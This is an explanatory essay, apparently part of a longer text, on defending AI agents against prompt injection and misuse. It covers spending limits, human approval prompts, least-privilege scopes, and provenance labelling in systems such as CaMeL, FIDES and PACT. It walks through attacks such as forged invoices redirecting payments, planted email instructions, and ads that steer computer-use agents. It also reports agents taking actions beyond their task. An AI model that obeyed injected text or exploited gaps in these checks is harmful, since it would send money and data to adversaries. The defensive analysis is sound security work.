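Stack Overflow argues that many companies never wrote such rules as software because their employees applied them by judgement. It advises developers to ask what the person in that job used to check. A refund clerk checks the date on the receipt, but may also accept a lamp on day 31 from a customer who has been in hospital. The code will refuse that customer, so the shop needs to offer them a way to reach a person.

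### Limits on totals

The refund rule applies to each refund separately. Suppose the shop also lets its assistant refund up to £5 when a customer says a delivery was late. Each refund is too small to worry about, but every customer who hears that a false claim worked can get £5 back on every order. So the shop also needs limits on totals, such as £20 per customer per month and £500 a day overall.

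*AGATE* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions, attaches such limits to each permission. A permission can have an expiry time and limits on the amount per call, the total amount and the number of uses. Each approved request counts toward the total and the number of uses. A request doesn't qualify if the program can't determine its amount.

In their review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined effects as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. One difficulty is that totals change while the application runs. Cedar is designed without a way to keep a running total, so the application has to look it up and send it with each request. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, explain how simultaneous requests can then exceed a limit. Suppose the shop has refunded £420 of its £500 daily limit when two chats each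 request an £80 refund at the same moment. Both checks read £420, find that another £80 makes exactly £500, and allow the refund, so the shop pays out £580 in total.

Peng and Wu tested this with 256 simultaneous transfers and a budget that allowed 50. When the application read the total, asked Cedar for a decision and then made the transfer, an average of about 81 transfers went through. When nothing could change the total between the check and the transfer, exactly 50 went through.

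The simplest way to do this is to handle one request at a time, but then unrelated customers have to wait for each other. The paper's system, MasuGate, locks only the totals that a request depends on. In a test where each operation took 10 milliseconds, it completed 86 operations a second, compared with 53 when handling them one at a time.

A shop usually can't lock an outside payment service in this way. It can instead subtract £80 from the day's allowance before it sends the refund, and restore the £80 only if the service confirms that the refund failed. *Agenra* (2026), a language for agents' permissions, also counts each call against its quota before the tool runs.

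If the whole shop shares a daily refund limit, an adversary could use it up by nine in the morning and prevent honest customers from getting refunds until the next day. Once the limit is reached, it may be better to send further requests to an employee than to refuse them all.

### What a person has to see before approving

An employee can also decide cases that the rule can't, such as a customer's claim that a lamp arrived broken. The employee's approval protects the shop only if it covers the exact action. If the employee approves "a refund on order 1042" and the model fills in the destination afterwards, the adversary may still choose where the money goes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the system executes. *Agenra* prevents this by tying each approval to one exact call and marking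 the approval as used before the tool runs.

Approvals can also go out of date. While an employee considers a request, a colleague may refund the same order by phone. The code must therefore recheck the facts just before payment or reserve the money while the request is waiting. In one of Peng and Wu's tests, competing requests used up the budget behind every pending approval when the system only rechecked, but every approval remained valid when it reserved the money.

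The approver also needs facts that don't come from the model. The refund call for order 1042 doesn't show when the customer bought the lamp. If the approval screen displays the model's explanation that the order is 12 days old, the employee sees the adversary's false claim repeated by the assistant. The screen should show the purchase date from the order system, next to the amount and the recipient.

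Many approval prompts offer much less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises any code in the script.

### How often people wave prompts through

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This alone proves little, since most of the requests are probably harmless. Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt partway through each session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

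Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. This may have lowered the overall figure, but the fall over a session is what one would expect if people stop reading prompts after seeing many of them.

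People also approve things they shouldn't when there are few prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 96 of the 238 out-of-task requests, or 40%. Most let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and about a third let it read private messages. No attacker was involved, and some participants may have welcomed the extra help.

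Another group in Yan's study first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 133 of the 199 out-of-task actions that these rules referred to them. This group ended up with less protection than the group that decided every action separately, because most of its rules only postponed the decision.

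Smaller studies of people who use agents in their work also find that prompts get little attention. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants read the prompts carefully, and 13 had chosen "always allow" to make them go away. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

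People are more attentive when they have something substantial to decide. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. A shop should therefore apply its refund rule automatically to ordinary cases and ask an employee only about the exceptions. The employee also has to answer through a channel the model can't write to, because, as Stack Overflow points out, a confirmation is not a control if the model can satisfy it by producing the right words.

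### Tasks that are hard to write rules for

The refund rule is easy to write because the shop knows in advance what a proper refund looks like. But a user may tell a personal assistant to "sort out my travel for next week", and nobody can list beforehand which messages, bookings and payments this will require. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) explains that general-purpose agents receive tasks in ordinary language, choose tools as they go, combine several systems and read untrusted content. Letting the agent choose its own permissions doesn't work well either. The paper cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

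One reply is to compute the permissions for each task. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, do this with OAuth scopes, the named permissions that services such as Gmail already offer:

1. MiniScope collects each service's scopes and the functions that each scope permits. A scope that permits everything another one does, and more, counts as broader.
2. The agent submits a plan that lists the functions it intends to call.
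3. MiniScope finds the least costly set of scopes that covers the plan.
4. The user grants or refuses any scope that the agent doesn't already have.
5. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes, and attaches the user's real credential only if the call is within them.

For step 3, let *x*ᵥ be 1 if MiniScope selects scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't. It minimises

Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ,

subject to the condition that at least one selected scope covers each planned call. The cost of a scope depends on how many functions it permits. The calculation is necessary because functions often have several suitable scopes, as 24 of Google Calendar's 37 do. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is always a single best answer.

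Suppose a user asks an agent to reply to an email about an event, and the email contains an instruction to delete the message afterwards. If the agent adds the deletion to its plan, it needs full access to the mailbox. MiniScope then asks the user for permission, which the user can refuse. This works if the user reads the request. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on their habits. With that many prompts, they may start approving requests without reading them.

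MiniScope can also find permissions that an application doesn't need. Zhu and colleagues found six cases of this among the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for instance, requested permissions for 50 functions but needed only 32 for what it offered.

However, MiniScope is a finer form of tool exposure and does not check the values in a call. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no guarantee if an attacker gets the agent to use the same tool with different arguments. If an employee grants the refund scope for the morning's tickets, MiniScope will allow a refund on order 1042 to any destination.

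*Beyond OAuth* (2026) addresses this gap by using the user's request to derive a permission that covers both the operation and its values. A request to pay Dana £80 would permit only that payment. In the paper's tests, the method allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call. It is likely to work best when the request determines the values. If the user asks the system to "deal with the morning's tickets", the values come from the tickets, which an adversary may have written.

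Where no rule is available, a second model can review each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that reads the user's messages and the proposed calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return, so text planted in a web page can't reach the reviewer directly. In a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the reviewer missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic does not recommend the reviewer as a replacement for careful human review of important systems. It would also be a poor fit for the shop's assistant, because in variant A the adversary writes the user's messages.

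The objection is a good reason not to expect a complete list of permitted actions for an open-ended task. Rules can still help, though, because an owner can limit consequences without predicting the agent's plan. For example, the traveller can set a budget, name the card the assistant may use and forbid deletions. The assistant could still follow instructions on a web page and book the wrong hotel within those limits. To block that booking and allow the right one, the code would have to track whether the hotel's name came from the traveller or from the page.

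## Tracking where the values in an action came from

An employee of the shop asks an assistant to pay the lamp supplier's latest invoice, which came by email. The employee is allowed to pay suppliers, the assistant has a tool for it, and the amount is ordinary. But the email is forged, and the bank account on the invoice belongs to an adversary.

Neither checking the employee's identity nor capping payments would catch this payment. A list of approved accounts would stop it, but would also stop the first payment to every new supplier. A genuine payment to a new supplier looks the same as this one, except that the account number comes from the employee rather than from a stranger's email. Siu and colleagues include this difference in their definition of security, which treats the same action as legitimate or as a violation depending on whose instruction led to it. *Provenance tracking* labels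 each value with the sources that influenced it, so that rules can take those sources into account.

### Labels on an invoice

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system from Microsoft that labels values as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A value computed from several others is trusted only if all of them are. For the invoice, this works as follows:

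1. The employee's request gets the label T.
2. The code fetches the email and labels everything in it U.
3. A model reads the account number and the amount from the invoice. Both get the label U.
4. The code makes a payment reference by joining the employee's words "June lamps" to the invoice number. T combined with U gives U.
5. Before it pays, the code checks the label on the account number. The rule requires T, so the code refuses.

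The employee can then find the account in the shop's supplier records, or phone the supplier on a number that isn't in the email. If the code takes the account from the records, its label is T and the payment goes through. The rule can allow an untrusted amount and reference, because a supplier is supposed to decide those, though the shop may still want to limit the amount.

Labels can hold more detail than T and U. Let *W*(*x*) be the set of people who could have written *x*, and *R*(*x*) the set of people allowed to read it. If *z* combines *x* and *y*, then

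*W*(*z*) = *W*(*x*) ∪ *W*(*y*) and *R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

If Ann and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Cara may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. The code can therefore block an email that would send Ann that summary.

### Copied values and program branches

Rajani and colleagues prove what such labels can achieve against confused-deputy attacks. They compare two ways of tracking influence in their model language.

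The simpler way tracks only copied values. It labels each value according to the memory locations that the program read to compute it, and it prevents the program from writing a value with an untrusted label to a protected location. This stops the value attack but not implicit influence, where the adversary's true-or-false setting only determines whether the program writes 41 or 42. The program can still write either number because both come from the program itself and have trusted labels.

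Tracking copies therefore prevents all confused-deputy attacks only under the same conditions as capabilities, except that only the protected part of memory, rather than all of it, has to start without write references to what the adversary wants to alter. A deputy that starts out with a refund tool still doesn't meet these conditions.

Full tracking also labels the program's current position. When the program reaches a branch, it combines that label with the label of the condition, and every write inside the branch must pass the check with the combined label. At the end of the branch, the program restores the earlier label. The adversary's setting now makes both branches untrusted, so the program can write neither 41 nor 42. Rajani and colleagues prove that full tracking prevents every confused-deputy attack in their language, with no conditions on the code or the memory. The proof exempts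 only endorsed code, which their definition also exempts.

Full tracking takes more work while the program runs, and it stops some harmless programs. If a branch depends on a less trusted location, the program cannot write to a more trusted location inside that branch, even if no adversary has touched either location.

### Why a language model spreads the untrusted label

Full tracking requires knowing which values affect which others, and a language model doesn't show this. Siu and colleagues define a function that identifies the inputs behind an action, but they present it as a theoretical requirement. In practice, someone would have to infer those inputs from the workings of a neural network.

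Costa and colleagues take the cautious approach and give a model's output the combined label of everything in its input. After the model reads one untrusted email, everything it writes later in that conversation is labeled untrusted. Suppose the employee types a supplier's correct account number for a payment and also asks for a summary of the morning's email. If the model reads the email first, the code will refuse the payment, even though the email had nothing to do with the payment.

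Costa and colleagues mention earlier research that looks for the messages that affected an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone. This approach can give a less restrictive label, but their own system doesn't use it.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design. It would handle the invoice like this:

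1. A *privileged* model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, which fetches the invoice email, extracts the account number and amount, and pays.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program.
3. When the program needs the account number, the interpreter gives the email to a *quarantined* model. This model has no tools and has to return a value in a set format.
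4. The interpreter records that the account number and the amount came from the email.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter applies the owner's policy for that tool. The policy can refuse an account from an untrusted source or ask the employee to approve it.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the program has no step that forwards anything, and the quarantined model can't add one. But the adversary can still influence which account number the quarantined model returns. In 2023 Willison proposed separating the two models. CaMeL's developers pointed out that separation alone leaves this gap, and they added the labels and policies to close it.

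### FIDES: hiding untrusted text in variables

Some tasks are hard to plan before seeing any data, so FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, lets the model choose its next step after each tool call. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents. It can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents, and the answer goes into another variable. If the model reads a variable's contents, the conversation takes on that variable's label.

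FIDES can also limit the form of an answer. To find out whether any of three emails asks for a meeting, the planning model needs only true or false. A policy can accept this answer even though it comes from untrusted text, because one bit is too small to carry an instruction. However, if the question is whether an order qualifies for a refund, an adversary who can change the answer could still gain £80.

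A tool call in FIDES has one label for the decision to make it and one for each argument. For the forged invoice, the decision is trusted, because the employee asked for the payment, but the account number is untrusted. A policy can require both to be trusted. But in their main experiments, Costa and colleagues used a payment policy that checks only the decision, so it would allow this payment.

### What the protection costs in completed tasks

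Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. Researchers plant instructions in the data the agent reads. AgentDojo then checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. It usually counts completed actions, but Costa and colleagues found cases where it counted a call that a policy had blocked.

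With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 planted instructions succeeded against an ordinary agent. None succeeded against FIDES with its policies on, once Costa and colleagues had removed three cases that they considered misjudged. The same was true of a simpler agent that kept a single label for the whole conversation. The two differed in how many ordinary tasks they completed when there was no attack:

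| Setting | No label checks | One label for the conversation | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worst on the travel tasks, where the policies allow many tools to run in an untrusted conversation and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, which is better at reasoning, FIDES completed 68% of them.

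A stronger model helps much less in banking. FIDES with o1 completed 56.2% of the banking tasks, the same share that Costa and colleagues classed as possible without letting untrusted data determine the steps. Many of the other tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies forbid.

For CaMeL, Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an agent without it. Later tests with the policies switched on are much less favourable:

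- In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.
- In *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 28.3% to 0.4%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 87.0% to 40.4%.
- *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL blocked every attack in the banking setting and completed 18 of 48 runs of ordinary tasks.

All three papers propose competing systems, and their tests used different models and adaptations of CaMeL, so the exact figures aren't comparable. In all three, though, CaMeL stopped nearly all of these attacks but also prevented half or more of the ordinary work.

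### What labels can't tell apart

*The LLMbda Calculus* also reports that in 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, a plan made in advance contains no step that the attacker could use, so the attack fails even without labels. For example, a plan to summarise recent transactions never calls the payment tool. Only the other 47 pairings test the labels.

Planning in advance doesn't always work, either. In one task, the agent had to follow a file's instructions exactly. With the policies off, CaMeL's planning model wrote a loop that could carry out any instruction it found in the file, which gave an attacker access to the tools again.

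The paper's own agent completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on. The agent's plans can endorse untrusted values, so it can do tasks such as paying a bill from a file. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. An attack of the same kind also succeeded in CaMeL's original tests, but its developers considered such attacks out of scope.

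A source label can't distinguish the genuine file from the false one, since both come from the same untrusted place. The forged invoice would present the same problem if the employee told the assistant to pay whatever account the invoice lists. The code would have to either refuse both genuine and forged invoices or pay both, unless it got the account from another source.

Labels also have to follow every path through a program, and CaMeL misses some. Suppose a program sets a variable to true, changes it to false if a customer's balance is low, and emails an outsider if the variable is still true. When the balance is high, the program skips the change. CaMeL raises a variable's label only in a branch that runs, so the variable still counts as public and the email goes out, revealing that the balance is high. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s. The language of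 Rajani and colleagues avoids it because each memory location has a fixed owner, whichever branch runs.

### Successors in 2026

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists two newer systems that extend this work. NeuroTaint follows labels through both models and ordinary code, and Agent-Sentry tracks whether untrusted sources have influenced sensitive arguments.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PACT, a system that gives each argument a rule based on its role. PACT treats a recipient, a command or a password more strictly than the text of a message. For example, if a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to a manager, the page may determine the body of the email but not the recipient.

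Fan and colleagues prove that a monitor with one rule for the whole call can't allow the honest email and block the attack. Both emails have a body taken from the page, so the monitor finds an untrusted argument in each, even though only the attack also takes its recipient from the page. They count CaMeL and FIDES as monitors of this kind, but this understates what the two designs can do. In Willison's account, CaMeL can check the recipient alone, and Costa and colleagues describe the same option for FIDES. The proof does apply to some policies written for these systems, such as those that ignore arguments altogether.

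On the three strongest models tested, PACT completed 38% to 46% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 29% to 31% for CaMeL, and no attack succeeded against either. On two of those models, the perfect security scores are only a small improvement, because an agent with no defence scored 96.3%, which corresponds to resisting 26 of the 27 attacks.

PACT also has to work out where each value came from. On 20 real tools, it identified the source correctly 77.4% of the time and the argument's role 87.1% of the time. It uses the stricter label when the correct one is uncertain, so some of these mistakes only block legitimate actions, but wrongly labeling a value T could let an attack through.

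Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a further weakness, because their plans need branches for things that may appear on it. A plan might include a step to close a cookie notice if one appears. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tests banner advertisements that imitate such notices. The plan stays the same, but the advertiser can influence which branch runs, much like the true-or-false setting in Rajani's example. The paper's defences, including checking the page's code and having a second model look at the screen, blocked some but not all of these attacks.

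*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes limiting the destinations and tools available in each branch. If a sensitive value or condition can't come from the user or an approved source, the system asks the user before it finalizes the plan. For the invoice, it would ask the employee for the account number. The employee might still copy it from the forged email, so the system should warn them not to when it asks.

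### Endorsing a refund

In variant B of the refund attack, an outsider's ticket names a new destination for the money. The destination is labeled U, so a rule that requires a trusted destination blocks the refund. But the order number and the request itself also come from the ticket. If the shop also tracks influence through decisions, every refund a customer requests by ticket is untrusted.

Variant A doesn't fit CaMeL's assumption that the person typing the request can be trusted. At the shop, that person may be the adversary, so the code has to label the customer's message U from the start. Tallam and Miller also criticise this assumption, because a phishing message can lead an honest user to paste in an attacker's text. They suggest screening the request first.

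That label exposes the forged order record, whose date came from the chat and not from the order system. But the forged date affects only the decision to make the refund. If the code fills in the order, the amount and the card from the shop's records, every argument is trusted, and a check that only tracks copied values would allow the refund on order 1042. Fan and colleagues likewise say that PACT cannot stop attacks in which a model calls a dangerous tool with trusted values.

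Tracking decisions would block this refund along with every legitimate one, because they all start with a customer's message. The shop therefore needs a way to endorse some requests. Its code can treat the message only as a request, apply the refund rule to the shop's own records, and endorse the refund if every condition holds. This check would endorse a refund on an order that really is 12 days old, but not on order 1042.

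The endorsement should cover only that refund. PACT's approvals work similarly. They keep the original sources on record, lift only the requirement that failed, and apply only to arguments with the approved role. If the shop marked the whole chat as trusted after one successful check, a customer could get a legitimate refund on one order and then use the same chat to attack another order.
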